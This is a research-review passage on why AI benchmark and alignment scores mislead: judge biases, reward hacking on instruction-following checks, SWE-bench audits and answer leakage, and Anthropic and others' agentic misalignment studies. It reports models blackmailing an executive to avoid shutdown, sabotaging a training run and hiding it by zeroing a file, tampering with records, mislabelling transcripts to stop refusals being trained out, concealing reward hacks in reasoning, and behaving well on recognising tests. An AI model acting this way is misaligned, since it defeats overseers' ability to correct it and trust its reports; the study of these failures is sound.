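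Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two older judges, and at most 6% for any of the newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five newer judges penalised it, sometimes enough to reject the better answer. Emotional tone and added citations influenced the newer judges at least as much as the older ones. Some of this may be sound judgment, since the citations were invented and the emotional rewrites may also have been less clear. The study did not test tone directly against factual errors, so it doesn't show whether judges still penalise sarcasm more than false statements.

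Developers can also replace LLM judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. A 2026 LLM judge typically costs 37 times as much. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models and found that answer order and emotional tone biased all of them. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

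A panel of judges is a good remedy only if the judges make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting gave little protection because the judges' errors overlapped. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.5, the paper's formula gives only 82%. Judges built on the same underlying model are likely to share errors, and five of the eight typed decision models come from the Qwen family.

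### Correcting for length

Older judges' liking for long answers was so well known that AlpacaEval's developers built a correction for it. Dubois and colleagues introduced the length-controlled win rate in 2024. It estimates how often a model would beat the baseline if their answers were equally long. The method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins on a question) = σ(*a* + *b* · tanh(*d*) + *c*)

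- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.
- *a* is how strong the model is relative to the baseline.
- *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across questions.
- *b* is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function makes very large differences in length count for little more than large ones.
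- *c* adjusts for the difficulty of the question.

To get the corrected win rate, the method sets *d* to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all the questions. If a model has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, then its raw win rate is 59% and its corrected win rate is 50%, ignoring question difficulty.

Correcting for length can reverse a ranking. Li and Xu trained Mistral-7B with two versions of their method. One produced answers averaging 2,895 tokens and the other 1,550. The model with longer answers had the higher raw win rate, 33.3% against 23.2%, but after length control the model with shorter answers led by 34.3% to 31.3%. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the corrected win rate as its main measure because of results like this.

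Length control corrects only for length, so a model can still gain by using headings, a confident tone or phrases the judge scores highly, as long as its answers don't get longer. The correction also can't separate padding from useful detail. If the judge generally rewards longer answers and a recipe teaches a model to include a safety warning it used to leave out, the correction may remove some of the credit for the warning. If the judge instead scored longer answers lower, *b* would be negative and the correction would raise a verbose model's score.

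*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization* corrects for length differently, by multiplying the win rate by the ratio of GPT-4's answer length to the model's. A model that writes twice as much as GPT-4 therefore loses half its score, however good the extra material is.

### Agreement with human votes

Supporters of judged benchmarks can reply that the scores match what people prefer. Li and Xu cite a rank correlation of 0.98 between AlpacaEval 2 and Chatbot Arena, and Li and colleagues cite 0.967 between Arena-Hard and the Arena's ranking on hard prompts. These correlations are strong evidence that judges can predict how human voters will rank a varied set of models. Companies building chatbots have good reason to care, since people won't use a model whose answers they dislike.

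But the votes record preference, and a voter who asks about a drug dose or a point of law usually can't tell which answer is correct. Votes on everyday requests also reveal little about how a model handles a dangerous one. In Feuer and colleagues' comparison, the human votes had a correlation of only 0.65 with LiveBench, though this figure comes from the same eight models. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and LLM judges, and shared weaknesses like these raise the agreement between the two.

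A high correlation across a leaderboard may also not hold for the comparisons a recipe developer needs. Leaderboards include models of very different ability, which are easy to rank, while a developer usually compares versions of one small model, some of them trained to score well with a similar judge. Feuer and colleagues found that Arena-Hard ranked an 8-billion-parameter model above GPT-4, which they attributed to verbose, didactic and blandly polite answers.

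### When a program does the grading

Developers can also train against graders that don't judge the quality of prose, such as a program that counts words. IFEval tests whether a model obeys precise instructions such as "mention the word 'abrakadabra' at least 3 times". It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, according to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026). A short program checks each type.

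Those programs also make convenient rewards for reinforcement learning. A developer adds IFEval's constraint types to new requests and rewards the answers that pass. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argued that most models had overfitted to this small set. They wrote IFBench, a test with 58 new types of constraint, and a separate set of 29 types for training, called IFTrain. For one 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, the results were:

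| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After further training on constraint checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same, with a reward model added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The gap between 81.1 and 25.5 reflects difficulty as well as any overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose hard constraints for IFBench. Their experiment varying the numbers inside the constraints gives more direct evidence of overfitting. Models scored lower on IFEval when the training numbers came from a different range, for example 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test, so some of what they had learned was specific to the training values.

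Training on the checks raised the IFBench score by 19 points, so much of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar constraints. AlpacaEval 2 fell by 12 points over the same training because neither IFEval nor IFBench checks whether the model has done what the user asked. Given a business problem about a flower shop and a list of words to include, one over-trained model just repeated the words. IFBench tests whether models obey new constraints, but its checks don't cover this failure either. Adding a reward model restored most of the AlpacaEval 2 score but lost most of the gain on IFBench.

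By October 2026 the problem had appeared in leading models. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, note that Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation site, measures instruction following using only IFBench's constraint scores. They had three LLM judges rate how well leading models answered the underlying requests, and models with higher constraint scores tended to get lower ratings. For one request, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation, which the judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the constraint check but got a rating of 2 from the judges.

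The team also ran the training themselves on five small model set-ups. Rewarding constraint checks raised the average IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9 but lowered the average quality rating from 4.51 to 2.96. These ratings come from an LLM judge, with the problems described above, but some failures are obvious without one, such as a one-word reply to a request to explain a piece of code. Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, measures how likely the original model would be to give the same answer if the prompt contained no constraints. Answers in a normal range get a bonus, and suspiciously predictable ones get nothing. With CALIF, quality held steady at 4.59, but the IFBench score rose only to 34.6, less than half of the earlier gain.

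Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tried to close the gap by checking content as well. In their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, a model drafts a document from an outline. Programs check the formatting, and an LLM judge checks whether each section covers what it should. Their training set, LIFT-Train, comes from the same generator and uses the benchmark's scoring rule as its reward. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and on LIFT-Train, and tested both on outside benchmarks as well:

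| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF (outside test) | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench (outside test) | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

IFTrain again pushed the model towards empty answers, and the median length of its responses fell from 114 words to 28.5. LIFT-Train avoided this, which supports the case for rewarding content. But it gained 40 points on LIFT-Bench and less than one point on each of the two outside tests, and gains that small could be noise. Some of the 40 points may reflect a real improvement at drafting long structured documents, which the outside tests don't measure. A developer who looked only at LIFT-Bench could not have known how little of the gain carried over to other kinds of instruction.

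## Training against alignment evaluations

Training a model on maths problems like those in a benchmark usually makes it somewhat better at maths. Training it on situations like those in an alignment evaluation is riskier. Evaluators test the model in a few situations, such as one in which it could lie to avoid being shut down, and use its choices to infer how it would behave in many others. If the developer trains the model to behave well in the tested situations, its score improves whether or not its behaviour changes elsewhere, so the evaluation may stop detecting a problem that the training hasn't fixed.

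Researchers have produced this outcome in a deliberately misaligned model. A paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained to cheat on coding tasks, which then began to misbehave in ways they had not trained it to. Later safety training produced good behaviour on chat-like evaluations, but the misalignment persisted when the model worked as a coding agent, so a developer who ran only the chat evaluations would have missed it.

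### Three ways to fix a blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published tests of what it calls agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent pursues its own aims against the people it works for. In the best-known scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

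Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe Anthropic's attempts to fix this. They blame Claude 4's safety training data, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without software tools. In an unfamiliar agentic setting, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people.

The main experiments measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic had pretrained the model before publishing the scenarios, so the model couldn't have learned about them from the web.

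The team first tried training against the test, using Claude to write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. An LLM judge removed the responses in which the assistant acted unethically, and the team fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest. Although these examples closely resembled the test, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

Next, the team improved the responses by generating them with an added instruction, for example to oppose deception and think carefully about the role of AI agents. It deleted the instruction before training. The new responses more often explained the ethical reasons for declining, where earlier ones might have ignored the opportunity. Training on them cut misconduct to about 3%.

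The third dataset, "difficult advice", looks quite different because a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The responses follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how its models should behave.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct on the three scenarios |
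|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant also explains its reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best test-like data with one twenty-eighth as many tokens, but its success depended heavily on the quality of the responses. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

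Two details make the result slightly less striking. The team tried many datasets and compared them on the same three scenarios, so the best ones probably benefited a little from selection. Luck could explain a difference of about a point, but not a fall from 22% to 1%. The advice data was also aimed at the fault, even though it didn't resemble the test. The process that generated it started from a summary describing a model willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests.

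### What carried over

The better datasets all nearly eliminated misconduct on the three scenarios, so Kutasov and colleagues needed another test to compare them. They used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall, ahead of those trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. They conclude that training on test-like scenarios had not reduced misalignment on these held-out measures, so its benefit was largely limited to the three scenarios.

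Anthropic trained only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model in situations far from its training data. This agrees with the experiments on Sonnet 4 but is weaker evidence, because released models differ in many other ways, including size and the rest of their training.

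Other material that didn't resemble the test also helped. In one experiment, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after the team trained it on documents about the constitution and on stories that showed AIs behaving well but were not about blackmail. In another, the team added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat-based safety training. The model never needed the tools, but it improved faster on the agentic scenarios. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

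Even the broader assessment covers a finite set of failures, and Kutasov and colleagues stress that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the agentic misalignment tests does not guarantee safety in other situations. They worked mostly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale, and can't fully explain why documents taught the constitution better than chats. They acknowledge that other companies might get different results, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

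### When direct training makes sense

Kutasov and colleagues recommend training directly on some faults, such as a specific jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. If a role-play request makes a model explain how to build a weapon, the developer wants the model to refuse that request and its variants, so training on them addresses the fault itself. The score on those prompts still shows whether this jailbreak works, but it is no longer evidence about other jailbreaks.

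The blackmail scenario is different because few users will ever put a model in that situation. It is useful because it suggests how the model behaves when its goals conflict with people's instructions. But developers can't always tell in advance whether a fault is isolated or a sign of a broader problem. A jailbreak that looks isolated may work because the model complies with any request wrapped in a sufficiently elaborate story. To find out, the developer needs to test the model with other elaborate stories that were not used in the fix.

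### New scenarios in summer 2026

Researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere later looked for failures in new settings. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran leading models through several simulated jobs, three of which they repeated 20 times per model:

- In the sabotage scenario, an agent at an AI company must help with a training run that it has objected to on ethical grounds.
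- In the fraud scenario, a company founder asks an agent to tidy up records that show a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself.
- In the leak scenario, an agent finds evidence that its company is about to publish a misleading safety result, and the leadership tells it to drop the matter.

For the Claude models, the number of runs with each failure was:

| Model | Interfered with the training run without permission | Tampered with records | Sent confidential information outside |
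|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Opus 4.5, which had scored zero on the original tests, interfered with the training run in 8 of 20 attempts. The Claude models told the team when they interfered. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. In one of those 11, it replaced a key file with zeros so that the run would appear to succeed while changing nothing. Models from several other companies did much worse than Claude on the fraud scenario, and DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records every time.

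The fourth failure directly affects how developers measure alignment. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused its operator's instructions, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said the opposite label would lead to that training, the error rate on the same transcripts was 3.3%. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the error rate to between 6.7% and 23.3% for the Claude models tested. An LLM judge's score for an alignment recipe may therefore depend partly on what the judge is told about how the score will be used.

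These scenarios are an imperfect fresh test. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, including Opus 4.5, so the rates probably overstate how common the failures are and can't support a ranking. The rates are also very uncertain, since 8 failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%. They tested neither Sonnet 4, the subject of the earlier experiments, nor Sonnet 4.5, so we can't calculate how much of the improvement on the blackmail test carried over, or whether training on test-like scenarios made less of it carry over.

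The new scenarios also test a somewhat different fault. In the blackmail scenario, the model acted to save itself or its goal, whereas in the summer scenarios, Claude models often overstepped because they had ethical objections. A recipe that teaches ethical reasoning could reduce the first kind of misconduct without reducing the second, and might even encourage the second, though Lynch and colleagues' experiments don't test this. The results show that a model can score zero on the old tests and still exceed its authority in other situations.

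### Training that hides the evidence

Evaluators often read the reasoning a model writes before its answer, looking for signs of cheating. Training can remove those signs while the cheating continues. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a model's written reasoning, as well as its answer, could affect its training score. Google looked at how often the model used reward hacks (solutions that earn a high training score without doing the task properly) and whether its reasoning mentioned them.

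Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An evaluator who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was apparently getting worse.

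In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so it shows that the risk exists but not how common it is.

### When a model recognises the test

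A model may also behave better in an evaluation because it recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It makes changes in a score ambiguous, because a recipe can affect both how a model behaves and how often it recognises a test. The rate of misconduct in a test is:

measured rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

The measured rate of misconduct is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*, where *r* is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, *a* is its rate of misconduct in those runs, and *b* is its rate in the others. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test (*a* = 0) and misbehaves 30% of the time otherwise (*b* = 0.3). If it recognises 20% of tests before training, the measured rate is 24%. If training raises recognition to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 3%. The model would still misbehave 30% of the time in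 real use if it takes the situation to be real.

Starting from the same checkpoint and running the same tests before and after training does not solve this problem. Sonnet 4 had not encountered the published scenarios in pretraining, but Anthropic's thousands of similar scenarios could have taught it what a staged dilemma looks like.

The best evidence concerns Sonnet 4.5, one of the two released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to evaluation awareness. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations of "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training.

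Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a more direct experiment using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which links patterns of internal activity to words the model is likely to say later. As Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, before it had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to such words, the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% in the normal test to about 7%, according to Lynch and colleagues.

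This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test, but doesn't show that the model would blackmail people 7% of the time in real use. Suppressing internal activity may affect other parts of the model's reasoning and may not remove every sign of recognition.

Haiku 4.5, the other released model trained on test-like scenarios, had a similar problem. Anthropic withheld the full agentic misalignment results from the system card it published with the model (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's outputs had often identified the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real emergencies. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for much the same reason.

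Counting such remarks is the usual way to measure evaluation awareness, but it can give the wrong answer. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute looked at how often two Claude models mentioned a test unprompted, and how often they identified one when asked afterwards:

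| Measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The first measure suggests that recognition fell, but the second suggests that the newer model was much better at it. Neither measures recognition during the task itself, because a model may notice without mentioning it, and the later question may prompt the model to consider a possibility it had overlooked.

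Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite research in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models. In the summer 2026 sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs where it remarked that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model's real behaviour is worse than its test results by some standard amount.

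Evaluators also cannot yet rely on reading a model's internal activity to tell whether it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognised a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's earlier internal activity, using ten simple classifiers, the J-lens, and a language model trained to interpret activations, but none worked reliably. However, the trained model mostly reacted to exam-style questions. In one set-up, it produced the symbol in 99.7% of its answers on MMLU but only 0.2% on agentic misalignment scenarios. The result is a poor guide to how well these methods detect recognition of staged dilemmas.

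*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour in a test can't show why it depends on signs of being tested. One model may have learned a narrow habit that works only in situations resembling the test. Another may have learned to behave well when it detects a test and to pursue other aims when it doesn't. The second would be considerably more worrying, but both could score 0%, and more runs of the same scenarios would not tell them apart.

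Making tests more realistic should help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes clues in the artificial environment, which designers can make more realistic, from clues in the task itself. Many alignment tests involve high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to AI models, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test no matter how realistic the emails and files look.

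## How benchmarks are revised after recipes catch up with them

The best-documented example of benchmark revision is SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Since 2023, developers have moved from the original to a cleaned-up subset and then to a harder successor, and OpenAI has published audits of both later versions.

### The original test and the Verified subset

In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each problem pairs a bug report or feature request with the change a human programmer made in response. The model gets the report or request and the earlier code, and must write its own change. That change must pass two sets of hidden tests, one for the requested change and one for whether everything else still works. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

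Some failures came from flaws in the benchmark. In one problem, a user complained that a machine-learning library ignored a setting. The hidden test required a warning in the exact words the library's programmers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such problems. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems, with three checking each one, and dropped any in which even one reviewer found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI and the original researchers released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

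GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, so the revision alone doubled its score. Verified has a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible problems.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best score on Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, looked at what was causing the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

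- 35.5% had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the task never mentioned.
- 18.8% had tests for things the task hadn't asked for. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model struggled with, so we can't extend it to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If no model could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, barely above the best model's existing score.

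GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID and description, the human programmer's fix, and the tests.
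2. Over 15 turns, it tried different prompts to get the other model to reveal details of the task, adjusting its approach after each reply.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained.
4. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

All three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) could reproduce some of the fixes or task descriptions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced details of the fix, including line numbers.

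Such exact recall is strong evidence of exposure, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points it added to the models' scores. The models could have learned the fixes without training on SWE-bench itself, because Django's current code contains them and its release notes describe them. A developer who removed every copy of the benchmark could therefore still train a model on the answers.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety announced the same switch for its public dashboard in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

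### SWE-bench Pro and the second audit

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* to be harder and less likely to leak. It has 1,865 problems from 41 projects. The average solution changes 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks need only one or two lines. To make the hidden tests fair, people added a list of requirements to each problem description. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public problems with these lists and 8.4% without them.

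The 731 public problems in Pro come from code under copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to deter companies from training on it. They kept the other problems private, with 276 drawn from start-up companies' code and 858 held in reserve to check for overfitting later. OpenAI's probe found fewer leaks in Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix for a Pro problem.

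According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the public *SWE-Bench Pro* problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Looser test conditions probably account for part of this. The 23.3% matches a GPT-5 result on an early leaderboard from Scale AI, which made the benchmark. Deng and colleagues got the same score with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. With GPT-5 set to reason for longer, they got 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% in their main results. Starting from 41.8%, the rise would be 38.5 points instead of 57. Scale Labs' leaderboard still mixes runs limited to 50 turns with runs allowed 250 turns and unlimited spending.

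*Separating signal from noise* also reports OpenAI's second audit. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates this audit to July 2026, five months after the first. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a parallel review with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

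As before, many tests were too strict or checked for things the task didn't mention. Some descriptions were misleading, and some tests were weak enough to pass an incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions specified one space and the hidden test required two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and didn't name a replacement.

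OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome because its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on Pro in tests by the analysis firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 64 to 84 on other benchmarks. But Artificial Analysis had itself dropped Pro in mid-June, after finding that some models had copied the correct solution from the project's change history, which they could access during the test.

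### Leakage, faulty grading and real progress

Faulty grading alone can't explain the rise in scores, because the faults were there from the start. Tests that are too strict lower every model's score and limit how high it can go. Scores rise only if something else changes, such as the models' ability, their access to the answers, or the test conditions.

The figures for Pro suggest that access to the answers played some part. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks. The AI agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Weak tests could explain 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. That leaves at least 26 tasks by the first count and 36 by the second that the model passed despite some other fault. It may have worked out the missing requirement from the surrounding code,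 remembered the fix from training, or looked it up.

Looking up the fix during the test inflates the score even if the training data was clean, but it is easier to prevent than training contamination. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which still reported a score on Pro after OpenAI's retraction, changed the test environment so that the model couldn't read the solution in the project's history.

There is also evidence of real ability. Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, which has 113 problems. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that these are drawn from private code to reduce the risk of leaks. The switch raised Codex's score on the firm's coding index from 65 to 76, so Codex must have done much better on DeepSWE than on Pro. Measuring progress over the eight months would require running the older models on DeepSWE too.

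### How the choice of questions favours some models

Makers of a new benchmark often try out candidate questions on current models and keep the ones those models fail. This makes the test hard, but it also collects faulty questions, and their share grows as models improve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer in the key. If a model fails all 50 and a fifth of the 950 sound questions, the benchmark will have 240 questions, 21% of them faulty. If a stronger model fails the same 50 but only one in 20 of the sound questions, the benchmark will have about 98 questions, about half of them faulty.

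Selecting questions that existing models fail also biases the benchmark against those models. Suppose two models each answer 80% of the candidate questions correctly, but their mistakes are unrelated. On a benchmark made only of the first model's failures, the first would score close to zero and the second about 80%. A new model trained with a different recipe could look like a large advance just because it makes different mistakes.

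Some benchmark makers prefer questions that separate current models, since a question that every model gets right doesn't help to rank them. But models differ in preparation as well as ability. If half of them have practised multiple choice, multiple-choice questions will separate them well, and the benchmark will partly measure that practice. Selecting questions this way is especially risky for safety tests. If every current model refuses to help with a particular crime, a request for that help doesn't separate them, so the makers may drop it. A later recipe could then weaken the refusal without anyone noticing.

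A third approach is to design benchmarks that agree with human votes. Arena-Hard consists of demanding prompts that a language model picked from Chatbot Arena, and its developers judged it partly by how closely its ranking of models matched the site's. Choosing a test for this agreement builds in the voters' preferences, including any liking for confident or heavily formatted answers. A version that exposed errors the voters had missed would agree with them less and so look like a worse benchmark. Companies also tune models to win Arena votes, and models that win them will tend to score well on a test chosen to match those votes.

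### Private and dated questions

Keeping questions private is the most direct protection against leaks, but it also makes faults harder to find. Outsiders could examine SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro, but not Pro's private problems, which came from a similar process and may have similar faults. GPT-5 scored 14.9% on the private problems, which use code from start-ups, and 23.3% on the public ones. Leaks could have raised the public score, but the start-ups' code may also be harder to work with.

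Companies' internal benchmarks are even harder to check. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing how it had vetted the tasks or giving results for any other company's model. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail with review results, any hidden requirements, checks for leaks, and a separate score on the cleaner questions, if any exist. OpenAI's second audit fell short of this because OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task.

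Dating the questions limits contamination without keeping the test secret, so outsiders can still check it. LiveCodeBench records when each coding problem was published, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. The evaluator has to trust the developer's stated cutoff date, and the supply of usable problems shrinks with each new model. Even a recent problem may closely resemble older ones, so the method does little to address training on the test task. A new batch of problems may also be easier or harder than the last.

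### Rewriting the old questions

New questions are expensive. Sun, Wang and colleagues note that GPQA's 448 questions cost more than $120,000, so researchers have looked for ways to rewrite existing tests automatically. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 such methods using two criteria:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model, one that hasn't trained on the benchmark, gets the same result (right or wrong) in the original and rewritten versions.
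- Contamination resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after it trains on the original benchmark.

They compared results question by question because two versions can give the same average score while testing different things. A model that gets questions 1 and 2 right in one version and questions 4 and 5 right in the other has the same accuracy on both.

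The team chose ten models that showed no sign of contamination on five benchmarks, then contaminated them deliberately. In the mild case, they mixed the benchmark with 20,000 ordinary instruction examples and trained on the mixture once. In the intensive case, they trained on the benchmark alone three times. Some of the average results on MMLU were:

| Version of the questions | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
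|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Some words replaced with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Six kinds of rewriting combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions on recall of facts and basic ideas | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Light rewording preserved the test but gave almost no protection against contamination, and the new questions, which protected well, were close to being a different test. A model that scored 60% on each of two unrelated tests would still have matching results on 52% of the questions by chance. No method meant to keep the original meaning resisted contamination better than the unaltered questions across all five benchmarks.

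Heavier rewriting can also introduce errors. When one method rewrote the TruthfulQA question "At what age can you vote?", it added a reference to the United States that made the answer in the key wrong.

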